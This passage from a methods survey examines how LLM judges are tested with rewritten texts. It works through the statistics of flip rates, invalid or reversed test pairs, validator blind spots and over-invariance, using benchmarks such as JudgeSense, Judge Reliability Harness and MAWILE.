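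Amirshahi and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on this limit. It follows a convention for studies that have no practical standard for what counts as a small difference. A limit based on how people use the scores would be better. If a conference could tolerate a shift of 0.1 points, relevance alignment would pass, but the other five RottenReviews metrics on the 0–5 scale would still fail, because each shifted by at least 0.29. The finding that many metrics respond to rewriting does not depend on the choice of limit.

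The list of six robust metrics is less secure. When Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring, 24 of the 29 classifications stayed the same, but three of the five that changed were for metrics on that list. Amirshahi and colleagues say the disagreements lie close to the statistical boundary. That is plausible for those three but less plausible for the other two, ScholarPeer's constructive value and overall score, because GPT-5 mini's results for both are far from the boundary.

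#### Six rewrites of one review

The 4,044 pairs are not 4,044 independent pieces of evidence. If the judge happens to score an original review too low, the differences for all of its rewrites come out too high. Suppose every score contains an independent random error with variance s². Each difference then has a variance of 2s², and two differences that share an original have a covariance of s², so their correlation is 0.5. With m rewrites per review and a correlation of ρ between their differences, n pairs carry as much information as

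$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs. For n = 4,044, m = 6 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 1,155. Reviews of the same paper may also resemble one another, which would reduce the number further.

The final version of the study acknowledges this nesting and puts more weight on the pattern across metrics than on individual results. Suppose, as a worst case, that all the pairs for each of the 160 reviewed papers are worth only one independent pair. The shift in analytical depth, 1.5 standard deviations, would still be about 19 standard errors from zero, well beyond the roughly 3.1 needed for significance. But no metric could qualify as robust, because the limit of 0.2 standard deviations would be only 2.5 standard errors from zero, and it must be about 2.9 or more for a metric to pass, even one whose average shift is exactly zero. The dependence therefore casts more doubt on the six robust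 verdicts than on the large shifts.

#### What the annotators checked

Three graduate students in computer science checked the rewrites in 50 randomly chosen pairs, and two of them read each pair. They rated how faithfully the rewrite kept the original's content and said whether both versions would give an author essentially equivalent feedback. Their average ratings for faithfulness were 4.28, 4.96 and 4.28 out of 5, and 94 percent of the answers about feedback were "yes".

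This is good evidence against the explanation that a few bad rewrites caused the shifts. Suppose 6 percent of the rewrites changed the feedback and the scores for the rest did not shift. To raise the average comprehensiveness score by 0.383 points, the bad rewrites would have to gain 0.383/0.06, or 6.4 points, on average, which is impossible on a five-point scale. A sample of 50 pairs could easily underestimate the share of bad rewrites, but even if the share were 15 percent, they would have to gain more than 2.5 points on average.

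Small improvements in most of the rewrites are harder to rule out. A reviewer might write, "The authors obviously haven't read the literature," and a model might change it to "The paper would benefit from a fuller discussion of earlier work." An annotator could reasonably call the feedback equivalent because an author would learn the same thing from both, but the second version is more polite. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) lists being "unbiased and written in a polite manner" under constructiveness in its scoring prompt, so a judge using that prompt should give the second version a higher score. The second version is also less accusatory, which could matter for objectivity or fairness.

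Amirshahi and colleagues argue that scores for constructiveness, objectivity and fairness should not change when the evaluation stays the same. For constructiveness, that is reasonable if the term means giving the author useful advice, but not if it includes courtesy. The annotators answered a question about content, so their answers don't establish that the two versions deserved the same scores on these criteria.

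In a direct check, readers would use each metric's rubric to score both versions without knowing which was the original. If they also scored the changed version 0.3 points higher on constructiveness, GPT-5 mini's shift would be correct. Measuring a shift of that size well would take more than 50 pairs. If the readers' score differences had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error would be 0.14 points with 50 pairs and 0.07 with 200.

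A change in tone does much less to justify the shifts in other metrics. Being polite does not make a review's technical claims less accurate, but ScholarPeer's scores for technical accuracy fell by 0.419 points. Depth scores also rose in ReviewEval but fell in ScholarPeer. If both use "depth" in roughly the same sense, at least one of these shifts is an error, whether or not the rewriting changed the depth. ScholarPeer scores a review against a human-written one, and Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the rewrites may lose points because they look less like the human-written review, but that would not justify the lower scores.

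### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

A tester can also accept that rewrites have side effects and try to cancel them. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) estimate how much an attribute, such as length or sentiment, affects a reward model's scores. They ask GPT-4o to rewrite a text so that only the attribute is reversed. But GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos as well, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effects of both changes.

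One solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the text twice, first changing the attribute being tested and then restoring it, and to compare the scores of the two rewrites. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so typos in the original don't affect the comparison. In one example, a film review full of typos starts with a vowel and gets a score of −7.6 from the reward model. The first rewrite starts with a consonant, the second starts with a vowel again, and both score −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero for the effect of the starting letter, while comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the reward model scores consonants two points higher.

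In symbols, let τ be the effect of the attribute, and let b(e) be the part of the score that depends on side features e, such as spelling. If the original has the attribute and side features e₀, the first rewrite has side features e₁ and the second has e₂, then

$$\text{original} - \text{first rewrite} = \tau + b(e_0) - b(e_1)$$

$$\text{second rewrite} - \text{first rewrite} = \tau + b(e_2) - b(e_1)$$

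The last two terms cancel on average if e₁ and e₂ have the same distribution. This requires that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. The formula also assumes that the score is a sum, so a typo lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the attribute.

Both assumptions can fail. A model that lengthens the kettle reply may invent a fact about refunds, while a model that shortens it is less likely to do so. The longer version would then contain more false claims in each comparison, and rewriting twice would not remove them. The assumption about the sum could fail because a typo might lower a formal reply's score more than a casual one's. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, mainly to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate.

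They also tested the method in two cases where they expected almost no effect. In the first, they added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. As they increased the share of misspelled words, the estimate from a single rewrite drifted further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it. In the second, they estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but only the double rewrite stayed steady when they made the longer reviews in the sample more positive. On real reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested, so some apparent length bias may come from the choice of texts.

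RATE gives an average effect, so a tester can't use it to determine whether a particular violation is a false alarm. It also doesn't establish how much an attribute should move the score, only how much it does.

### When the validator shares the judge's blind spots

Many testers use language models to rewrite, check and judge texts, and these models may miss the same things. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026), the model verifies the meaning and grammar of each text it generates. A model that misunderstands a condition when rewriting a text may well misunderstand it again when checking the result. Cho and colleagues mention a similar risk, because Hermes 2 wrote their more complex transformations and was also one of the three models they tested. Hermes 2 had the highest failure rate of the three, 21 percent, so it gained no obvious advantage,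 but it might have failed more often on another model's rewrites.

Errors shared by the validator and the judge can make the judge look better than it is. Suppose a tester inserts a false claim into each of 100 replies. The validator detects 80 of the false claims and discards the other 20 replies as failed edits. The judge also detects 80 of the 100 claims, so its true detection rate is 80 percent. But its measured rate depends on whether the two models miss the same claims, and it is 100 percent if they miss the same 20.

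| Errors of the judge and validator | Replies kept | False claims the judge notices | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Identical | 80 | 80 | 100% |

With identical errors, the validator removes exactly the replies that would have exposed the judge.

Invariance tests can go wrong in a different way, by favoring a worse judge over a better one. If the validator doesn't count slang against professionalism, it approves the casual kettle reply as deserving the same score. A judge that makes the same mistake then passes, while a better judge fails because it lowers the score.

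A validator from a different developer may help, but models trained on similar texts can still share errors. The tester can measure some of the problem by giving the validator pairs known to be bad, as Tran did with edits intended to change the content. The bad pairs should suit the criterion. For example, an edit could drop a condition to test accuracy or add slang to test professionalism. If the validator approves none of 50 such pairs, it would probably approve fewer than 6 percent of all pairs of that kind.

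People should also check a random sample of the real pairs, which has to include pairs that the judge passed and pairs that the validator discarded. Checking only the violations by hand, as Cho and colleagues did, can find false alarms but not faults hidden by a shared blind spot.

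## How wrong relations distort consistency figures

Any check will miss some bad pairs, where the two versions differ in a way that should change the verdict. A judge that notices the difference and changes its verdict is then wrongly counted as inconsistent. These false alarms most affect the judges that are best at noticing real differences, so bad pairs can rank judges in the wrong order as well as inflate their flip rates.

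### The bias in an observed flip rate

Take a judge that returns pass or fail. A pair is valid if the original and transformed texts deserve the same verdict, and invalid if they deserve different ones. Let π be the share of invalid pairs in an invariance test, v the judge's flip rate on valid pairs, and s its flip rate on invalid pairs. Over the whole test, the tester observes a flip rate of

$$F = (1 - \pi)v + \pi s$$

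The tester wants to know v, because only flips on valid pairs are errors. The verdict should change on an invalid pair, so a high s is a good sign. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are invalid and two judges take the test.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate on valid pairs, v | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Flip rate on invalid pairs, s | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Part of F from valid pairs, 0.8v | 0.016 | 0.064 |
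| Part of F from invalid pairs, 0.2s | 0.180 | 0.040 |
| Observed flip rate, F | 0.196 | 0.104 |

Judge A is better in both respects. It changes its verdict without reason a quarter as often as judge B, and it detects 90 percent of the real differences, while judge B detects 20 percent. But judge A's observed flip rate is almost twice as high, and about 92 percent of those flips are correct.

Subtracting v from both sides of the formula gives the size of the error:

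$$F - v = \pi(s - v)$$

The error grows with the share of invalid pairs, π, and with the judge's ability to tell invalid pairs from valid ones. It is zero for a judge that flips equally often on both. Running more pairs of the same kind doesn't reduce the error, because π stays the same.

Fewer than a fifth of the pairs are enough to reverse this ranking. Judge A looks worse than judge B whenever 0.7π > 0.06(1 − π), or once π exceeds about 8 percent. Real test suites may well reach that level, since Ludwick and Hsiao found more than a quarter of the fixed list's pairings unsuitable for the judge's criterion, although not every text in an unsuitable pairing deserves a new score.

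Faulty test material can also make a judge look biased. Datta and Baitalik, in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, studied whether judges penalize hedged answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. A small pilot suggested a large penalty when the judge scored one answer at a time. The penalty largely disappeared after they repaired the templates that produced the texts, added quality checks and built a benchmark of 5,120 short questions and answers. Because the pilot was small, chance may also have contributed to the first result. The judge still preferred the assertive answer when comparing two equally correct ones, but that preference is not a mistake about correctness.

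### What a tester can conclude without knowing s

To measure s, somebody has to find the invalid pairs, and a tester who had found them all would simply remove them. More often the tester has only a rough estimate of π. Solving the formula for v gives

$$v = \frac{F - \pi s}{1 - \pi}$$

Since s must be between 0 and 1, v must lie between two limits:

$$\max\left(0, \frac{F - \pi}{1 - \pi}\right) \le v \le \min\left(1, \frac{F}{1 - \pi}\right)$$

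For judge A, the lower limit is −0.005, which the tester raises to 0, and the upper limit is 0.196/0.8, or 0.245. For judge B, the lower limit is −0.12, also raised to 0, and the upper limit is 0.13. The true values of 0.02 and 0.08 are inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap so much that the tester can't tell which judge is more consistent.

If a judge flips at least as often on invalid pairs as on valid ones, which seems a safe assumption for most judges, then v can't exceed F, and the upper limits fall to 0.196 and 0.104. The order of the two judges is still uncertain.

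The ranges stop overlapping when the observed flip rates differ by more than π. Here they differ by 0.092, well below the π of 0.2. If the tester could reduce the invalid pairs to 1 percent, the observed rates would be 0.029 for judge A and 0.081 for judge B. The limits would then be 0.019 to 0.029 for A and 0.072 to 0.082 for B, so A would be the more consistent judge whatever the values of s.

The estimate of π is also uncertain. If people check 100 random pairs and find six invalid ones, the true share could plausibly be as high as 12 percent. A larger π widens the range at both ends, so calculating with 12 percent is more cautious than calculating with 6.

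### Relations that point the wrong way

A directional relation can be backwards. A tester who expects the casual kettle reply to score higher for professionalism will fail a perfect judge every time. If only some of the tests have this fault, the damage is milder. Let ρ be the share of tests with the wrong direction, and let d be the share of cases in which the judge moves its score in the correct direction, leaving ties aside. If d is the same for both groups of tests, the judge's pass rate is

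$$P = (1 - \rho)d + \rho(1 - d) = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)d$$

If a tenth of the directions are reversed, a judge that is right 95 percent of the time passes 86 percent of the tests, and one that is right 60 percent of the time passes 58 percent. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 28, but the better judge stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the directions are wrong. Invalid pairs in an invariance test are more dangerous, since judges A and B changed places when only 8 percent of the pairs were invalid.

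### Tolerances that are too narrow or too wide

With the earlier tolerance of 0.5 points for averages over five calls, a judge that treats both texts alike fails about 5 percent of the tests by chance. Halving the tolerance to 0.25 raises that failure rate to about 32 percent. If the tolerance is widened to 1.5 instead, a judge that scores accuracy but takes a full point off every bulleted reply passes about 98 percent of the tests.

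Exact matching is a very narrow tolerance for comparing free text. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that it accounts for much of the sensitivity to prompt wording reported in earlier work. Exact matching rejects a correct answer in unexpected words, such as "the French capital" where the answer key has "Paris", so a model can seem to lose accuracy when a new prompt changes only how it phrases its answers. The study tested seven language models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. When a language model judged the answers instead, performance was much more consistent and model rankings were more stable.

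A judge that accepted almost anything would have produced the same stable results by hiding real changes. The human study in *Flaw or Artifact?* is evidence against this explanation, because annotators largely agreed with the judges.

### Leaving out the pairs that matter

A tester who worries about invalid pairs can end up discarding valid ones. Suppose a test of an accuracy judge has 600 pairs with harmless typos, on which the judge flips 2 percent of the time, and 400 pairs with a new layout, on which it flips 20 percent of the time. The overall flip rate is 9.2 percent. If the tester drops the layout pairs because a judge might reasonably consider layout, the flip rate falls to 2 percent and the test no longer measures the judge's layout bias.

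A strict validator can have the same effect by keeping only near-copies. Suppose half of the valid paraphrases are light edits, on which a judge flips 1 percent of the time, and half are thorough rewrites, on which it flips 9 percent. Its flip rate on all valid paraphrases is 5 percent. If the validator keeps 90 percent of the light edits and 10 percent of the thorough rewrites, the tester measures only 1.8 percent. Every remaining pair is valid, so π is zero and the formula gives no bias, but the figure no longer represents valid paraphrases as a whole. Reporting how many pairs the validator rejected, and how much the text changed in those it kept, would let a reader notice the problem.

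### JudgeSense and the reversed YES

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) test whether judges change their verdicts when an instruction is reworded but asks for the same thing. They withdrew data from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which one instruction didn't meet that condition. Four of its five factuality instructions asked, in different words, whether a response was correct. The fifth asked whether the response contained errors and told the judge to answer NO if it was accurate. A judge that found a response accurate both times had to answer YES to one kind of instruction and NO to the other, and the benchmark recorded this as a flip. A judge that overlooked the reversal and answered YES both times looked consistent.

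What gave the fault away was that every judge had nearly the same flip rate. The formula for reversed directions explains why. Suppose a benchmark uses all ten pairings of five instructions equally often. Four of the ten include the reversed one. If v is the share of cases in which a judge really changes its mind between two wordings, its answers differ in a share v of the normal pairings and 1 − v of the reversed ones, so

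$$F = 0.6v + 0.4(1 - v) = 0.4 + 0.2v$$

A very steady judge with v = 0.01 would have an observed flip rate of 40.2 percent, and one with v = 0.11 a rate of 42.2 percent. The reversed instruction inflates the flip rates and removes four fifths of the difference between the judges. A uniform rate close to zero might only mean that all the judges were steady, but a uniform rate this high is hard to explain by the judges' behavior. Bellibatlu and colleagues likewise inferred that a rate that does not vary with the model is a property of the instrument. They discarded the exact rate along with the data.

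They could have kept the fifth instruction and treated NO as YES. They wrote the software for this but decided to remove reversed questions, because following a reversal tests comprehension. They acknowledge that this can only make judges look more consistent, since reversed questions are among the hardest.

#### The rebuilt benchmark

The new version has 880 items for four tasks, all in English:

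- 250 statements that the judge marks as correct or incorrect
- 250 summaries that it scores for coherence from 1 to 5
- 250 searches about COVID-19 for which it picks the more relevant of two passages
- 130 questions for which it picks the better of two responses

Each task has five wordings of the instruction, which make ten possible pairs, and each item appears under one pair. For the two tasks that involve choosing between texts, the benchmark also presents the texts in both orders.

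A program checked that, in each of the forty pairs, both wordings use the same set of answers, neither reverses the meaning of an answer, both name the right criterion, and the two aren't near-duplicates. No person or model checked whether the two wordings mean the same thing, so Bellibatlu and colleagues state their equivalence as an assumption.

That assumption is easier to accept for some tasks than for others. All five coherence instructions ask for a coherence rating from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent). The preference instructions variously ask for the "better" response, the one "of higher quality" and the "stronger" one. A plain answer that solves the user's problem might be better than an elegant one without being of higher quality.

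#### The repeat baseline

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each wording twice to allow for the judge's own instability. They subtracted the flip rate between repeat runs from the flip rate between wordings (they work with agreement rates, so their results have the opposite sign). For Claude Haiku 4.5 on coherence, 20.8 percent of scores changed between wordings and 0.2 percent changed on a rerun, so the rewording added 20.6 percentage points.

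This subtraction can hide a judge's sensitivity to wording. Let p_k be the probability that the judge gives verdict k to an item under one wording, and q_k the probability under the other. If the runs are independent, two runs under the same wording agree with probability Σp_k² or Σq_k², and two runs under different wordings agree with probability Σp_kq_k. The flips that the rewording adds are then

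$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right) - \sum_k p_k q_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Suppose one judge always passes every item under the first wording and always fails the same 40 percent under the second. The rewording adds 40 points to its flip rate. A noisier judge passes each item with probability 0.8 under the first wording and 0.4 under the second. Its pass rate also falls by 40 points, but the rewording adds only 16 points to its flip rate, because its verdicts already vary when the same wording is repeated. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where a judge's repeat flip rate exceeds 10 percent, which excludes 11 of the 98 judge-task combinations.

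When Haiku scored the same summaries inside agent software that sent items in batches of fifty, 44.0 percent of its coherence scores changed between wordings and 31.6 percent changed on a rerun. Judged only by the 12.4-point difference, Haiku looks less sensitive to wording than before, although its scores changed more than twice as often.

#### What rewording did to 25 judges

The table gives the average increase in flip rate for the judges with usable results. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider an increase of less than 2 points too small to matter in practice. They set this threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

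| Task | Judges | Increase in flip rate | Clearly above 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points | Yes |
| Factuality, yes or no | 24 | 5.7 points | Yes |
| Preference, A or B | 20 | 4.5 points | Not established |
| Relevance, A or B | 24 | 3.4 points | Not established |

In the last column, models from the same developer count as related evidence, since three sizes of Qwen3 are not independent judges. Without this correction, all four tasks would pass the threshold. The benchmark includes no OpenAI models, so the averages don't cover one of the most widely used families.

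The bounds help to decide how much of this could come from wordings that differ in meaning. Invalid pairs can't add more flips than there are invalid pairs, so they could account for the whole increase on coherence only if the correct score differed between the two wordings for at least 18 percent of the summaries. That is hard to believe when the instructions are so alike. They could account for the whole increase on preference if the better response and the higher-quality response differed in 5 percent of the items and the judges noticed 90 percent of those differences. The preference result is therefore much weaker evidence of a fault.

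Much of the increase on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped scores of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low, the average increase fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, or from three times the figure for factuality to about 1.3 times. In most disagreements, the score changed by a single point. The larger figure matters to someone who needs exact scores, and the smaller one to someone who only sorts summaries into good and bad.

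Wordings can also differ in how strictly they require a short answer. Two of the relevance instructions do not clearly require a single letter. The software couldn't read Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers in 32.7 percent of its relevance judgments under one wording of the pair and 12.2 percent under the other. The benchmark counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, so the apparent increase of 15.8 points in the model's flip rate is weak evidence about its judgment of relevance. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave this result out of their comparisons.

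They also report a fault in the rebuild that they could not have found by inspecting the wordings. The program assigned instructions to items in step with the alternation of correct and incorrect answers, so the pair of wordings revealed the right answer. For two of the wordings, 75 percent of the items had the same label, so a judge that always gave one answer would have seemed to respond strongly to the wording. They found this kind of fault by checking what simple rules with no understanding of the text would score, and they recommend that other benchmark designers do the same.

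### Rewritten essays that may deserve new scores

The essay tests in *Judge Reliability Harness* used the scores of ten PERSUADE essays as the correct scores for their paraphrased, lengthened and shortened versions. But graders score those essays on the quality of the writing, which such edits can change.

Suppose a pupil writes, "School uniforms is good because nobody get bullied for there clothes." A model might paraphrase this as "School uniforms are beneficial because they protect students from bullying over their clothing." The claim and the reason are the same, so a judge scoring only the argument should give both versions the same score. But the paraphrase also corrects three errors and uses a richer vocabulary. If the whole essay improves this much, a judge of writing quality should give it a higher score.

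The expected scores for the longer versions are also doubtful. The harness's instructions call for added explanation, and explaining reasons is a large part of what pupils have to learn about writing arguments. A rubric that rewards well-developed reasons would justify a higher score for the longer essay and a lower one for the shortened essay.

#### Matching a label or staying consistent

The harness reports how often a judge's score equals the expected score, which for these rewrites is the original's label. It does not compare the judge's score for the rewrite with the same judge's score for the original. The two comparisons can give opposite results, as in this example of an essay with a label of 4:

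| Judge | Score for original | Score for paraphrase | Consistent? | Matches the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one point too generous | 5 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Erratic | 2 | 4 | No | Yes |

A low match rate can mean that the judge is inconsistent, that it is consistently too generous or too severe, or that the rewrite deserves a different score. Unchanged copies help separate these explanations because they can't deserve a different score. The table shows the four judges' average match rate on PERSUADE.

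| Version of the essay | Match with the expected score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 37.5% |
| New layout (three tests) | 35.0% to 52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% |
| Longer | 42.5% |
| Shorter | 47.5% |

The judges matched the label less often on unchanged copies than on paraphrases, so a match rate of 60 percent for paraphrases doesn't by itself show that paraphrasing disturbed the judges. The same goes for layout. *Judge Reliability Harness* concludes that layout changes reduce reliability more than wording changes do, but on PERSUADE the three layout tests average 42.5 percent, slightly above the figure for unchanged essays.

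The paper's figure of 40 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the paraphrased essays is also uncertain, because the paper's summary of the same test lists 50 percent as the lowest result of any judge. In that summary, 40 percent is the lowest paraphrase result on FORTRESS, one of the safety benchmarks, so the two figures may have been confused. The test used ten essays, so 40 and 50 percent differ by one essay. Even if 40 percent is right, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 69 percent.

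Average errors give a little more information than match rates, because they show how far the scores were from the labels.

| Judge | Average error on unchanged copies | Average error on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 points | 1.20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 points | 1.20 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 points | 0.60 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.10 points | 0.80 points |

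GPT-4o's and Llama's scores were closer to the labels when they judged the paraphrases, which we would not expect if rewording generally confused judges. Gemini's scores moved much further away. Gemini may have been sensitive to wording that shouldn't matter, or it may have given better writing higher scores. The averages don't show whether its scores rose or fell, and with so few essays, some of the change may be due to chance.

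#### What the human review supports

Human reviewers checked the rewritten essays before the judges scored them and made no edits, because the rewrites "appeared to satisfy the intended reliability tests". On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, they did edit 14 of the 16 transcripts that a model had changed to make the agent's work worse. Their approval of the essays is therefore reasonable evidence that the paraphrases kept the original meaning and that the longer versions were longer.

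It is much weaker evidence that the essays deserved their old scores. The paper doesn't report whether anyone scored the rewrites with the essay rubric, how many people reviewed them, or how often the reviewers agreed. Gemini 3 Pro checked whether the changed texts in the harness had their intended labels, but the paper doesn't compare the model's decisions with those of trained essay raters.

Trained raters could settle this with a blind comparison like the one described for the peer reviews. Suppose they compared a larger set and found that 30 percent of the paraphrases deserved a new score, and that a judge had changed its score for 60 percent of the pairs. The bounds would then put its flip rate on the valid pairs between 43 and 86 percent, so the judge would be unreliable even after a generous allowance for improved writing. If it had changed its score for only 25 percent of the pairs,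 the lower limit would be zero, because all of those changes could have been correct.

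## Judges that stay consistent by ignoring differences

A judge that answers "4" to everything has a flip rate of zero on any invariance test. Even if a tester removed every invalid pair, this judge would tie with a perfect one and beat any good judge whose scores vary slightly at random, so flip rates alone aren't enough to rank judges.

The constant judge is an extreme case of over-invariance, which means treating texts as equal when the criterion separates them. In symbols, a judge is over-invariant for a criterion c and a transformation T of a text y when

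$$J(T(y), c) = J(y, c) \quad \text{although} \quad q_c(T(y)) \neq q_c(y)$$

A judge can be over-invariant without giving every reply the same score. It might give a reply about toasters a low accuracy score but give the kettle reply a 5 whether the limit is 30 days or 90.

### A directional partner for each invariance relation

To detect over-invariance, a tester has to pair each invariance relation with a directional relation under the same criterion. Suppose a tester checks that typos don't change accuracy scores and that slang lowers professionalism scores. A judge that marks down slang but gives every reply a 4 for accuracy passes both tests, so the tester doesn't learn that it would accept the 90-day reply.

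Two edits to the kettle reply are enough to give two criteria a test of each kind:

| Edit | Factual accuracy | Concision |
|---|---|---|
| "30 days" becomes "90 days" | Lower | Same |
| The reply repeats its two conditions | Same | Lower |

A judge that always answers "4" fails both tests that require a lower score, while one that takes off points for any fault, whatever the criterion, fails both tests that require the same score.

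The partner edit should also be about as hard to notice as the harmless one. If the whole kettle reply were replaced with a soup recipe, almost any judge would give it a lower accuracy score, even a judge that ignores numbers.

Chen and colleagues report the two properties as a pair. S is the share of criterion-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R is the share of criterion-changing edits after which it changes. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R doesn't help, because both of these useless judges average 0.5.

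The study measured S and R for seven judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", and others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". Three annotators confirmed the intended direction for 246 of 288 such edits. The annotators agreed too rarely about edits meant to lengthen a claim without changing its meaning, so the study dropped those from the invariance tests. They disagreed partly because the model writing the edits had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a new claim.

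Each judge gave graded scores, and Chen and colleagues chose a cutoff for each that kept S at 0.90 or above. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, 0.561, with an S of 0.917. Llama 4 Scout tied for the highest S, 0.979, and had the lowest R, 0.093. Part of this contrast comes from the cutoffs, because a stricter cutoff raises S and lowers R. But even the judge with the highest R missed more than two in five of the changes that mattered. The judges detected 38 percent of the edits that widened a claim and 26 percent of those that made one more certain. Deleting a hedge changed the verdict 21 percent of the time. Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may detect more.

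#### Scores squeezed toward the middle

Some judges behave partly like the one that always answers "4". On the Brazilian practice essays, which are scored from 0 to 1000, Sunkavalli found that judges on average scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. The judges' averages for the two groups were therefore 278 points closer together than the human averages.

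He treats these figures as upper bounds. Human scores contain random errors, so the essays with the lowest scores include some that a person scored too low by chance, and a second score would tend to be higher. For the same reason, a second score would tend to be lower for the essays with the highest scores.

Compressing a judge's scores into a narrower range can make it look more consistent. Suppose a judge of accuracy wrongly deducts 0.8 points from every bulleted reply, which violates an invariance relation with a tolerance of 0.5. Moving all its scores halfway toward 3 would shrink the error to 0.4 points, and the judge would pass. It would still rank every reply as before, and it would deduct only half a point for a false claim that used to lose a reply one point.

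### MAWILE

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tests a judge with both kinds of relation and needs no gold labels. A developer supplies the judge and some typical items. The software can then change the judge's prompt, its rubric, the question or the response.

Its catalog has 16 changes that should leave the verdict alone and 7 that should make it worse. For each change, it lists which part of the input is altered, when the change applies, how to produce and check it, and which relation should hold. A planner model reads the judge's configuration and some of the items, then proposes a set of changes, which the developer can edit. Another model checks rewrites whose meaning could have shifted, and the software discards those that fail.

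Before changing an item, the software runs the judge on it several times. The baseline verdict is the average of these runs for numeric scores and the most common answer otherwise. The runs also give the repeat flip rate.

MAWILE uses directional tests only for judges that score one response at a time. In a pairwise comparison, making the worse response even worse should not change the preference, and making the better one slightly worse may still leave it preferred.

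#### A planner that read the rubric

In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 250 items from MT-Bench, a collection of conversations, on a scale of 1 to 10. The planner proposed nine invariant and five directional changes. It left out changes in length because the rubric rewarded depth, so a longer or shorter response might deserve a different score.

Reordering the rubric's criteria changed 15.9 percent of the scores by more than the tolerance, compared with 4.0 percent when nothing changed. One item's average fell from 9.5 to 2.0. Reordering independent criteria doesn't alter what they require, so these score changes are good evidence of a fault. The judge also detected none of the responses that broke a formatting requirement. This is over-invariance if the rubric covers following instructions, but a judge scoring only depth should ignore the format.

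In this example, the developer's invariance tests counted a one-point change as "unchanged", while the directional tests counted any decrease as a detection. A judge that took one point off every edited response would therefore pass both kinds of test without telling harmless edits from harmful ones. The developer could prevent this by requiring the drop in a directional test to be larger than the invariance tolerance.

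#### The steadiest judge on MT-Bench

Hassell and colleagues compared three judges on MT-Bench, on Search Arena (pairs of answers to questions that require a web search) and on GSM8K (answers to school mathematics problems, which the judge marks right or wrong). They used two models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3, to write the changes, and the ranges in the table show the results with each.

| Data and judge | Accuracy | Repeat flip rate | Invariant flip rate | Detection rate |
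|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6–56.0% | 2.3–3.2% | 5.7–6.0% | 62.9–65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0–59.1% | 4.0–5.3% | 11.7–12.2% | 65.4–68.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.6–51.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 2.4–2.8% | 47.4–53.0% |
| **Search Arena** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.0–62.0% | 5.2–5.3% | 10.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.1–66.1% | 1.6–2.6% | 8.1–8.6% | Not tested |
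| Gemma 3 4B | 53.3% | 0.3–0.4% | 13.8–16.0% | Not tested |
| **GSM8K** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0–96.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 41.1–54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0–98.4% | 0.3% | 0.3–0.6% | 48.6–67.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.4–90.8% | 0.4–0.7% | 3.6–3.9% | 9.2–10.0% |

On MT-Bench, someone choosing the judge with the lowest flip rate would pick Gemma, which was the least accurate of the three and the least likely to notice damage. Most of its advantage over GPT-5.6 Luna came from random variation. Once the repeat flip rate is subtracted, harmless changes added 2.3 points to Gemma's flip rate and 2.5 to 3.7 points to Luna's. Luna's detection rate was at least 12 points higher than Gemma's with either writer.

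If any decrease in score counts as detection, a judge whose scores vary at random will sometimes appear to detect damage that it missed, which favors DeepSeek and Luna over the steadier Gemma. Detection rates also depend on which model writes the damaged text. Switching from Qwen to Kimi changed them by 7.5 points on average, compared with 0.5 points for invariant flip rates, and raised DeepSeek's detection rate on GSM8K by 19 points.

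A judge that is steady on one task also doesn't necessarily stay steady on another. Gemma had the highest invariant flip rates on both Search Arena and GSM8K, and on GSM8K it also missed about 90 percent of the damage. So the same judge can react to changes that don't matter and ignore changes that do. Some of the missed damage may not have called for a new verdict, since a solution can lose its last sentence and still be correct. But the other judges faced the same kinds of edit and detected four to seven times as much damage.

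### Does a reversed criterion require a reversed verdict?

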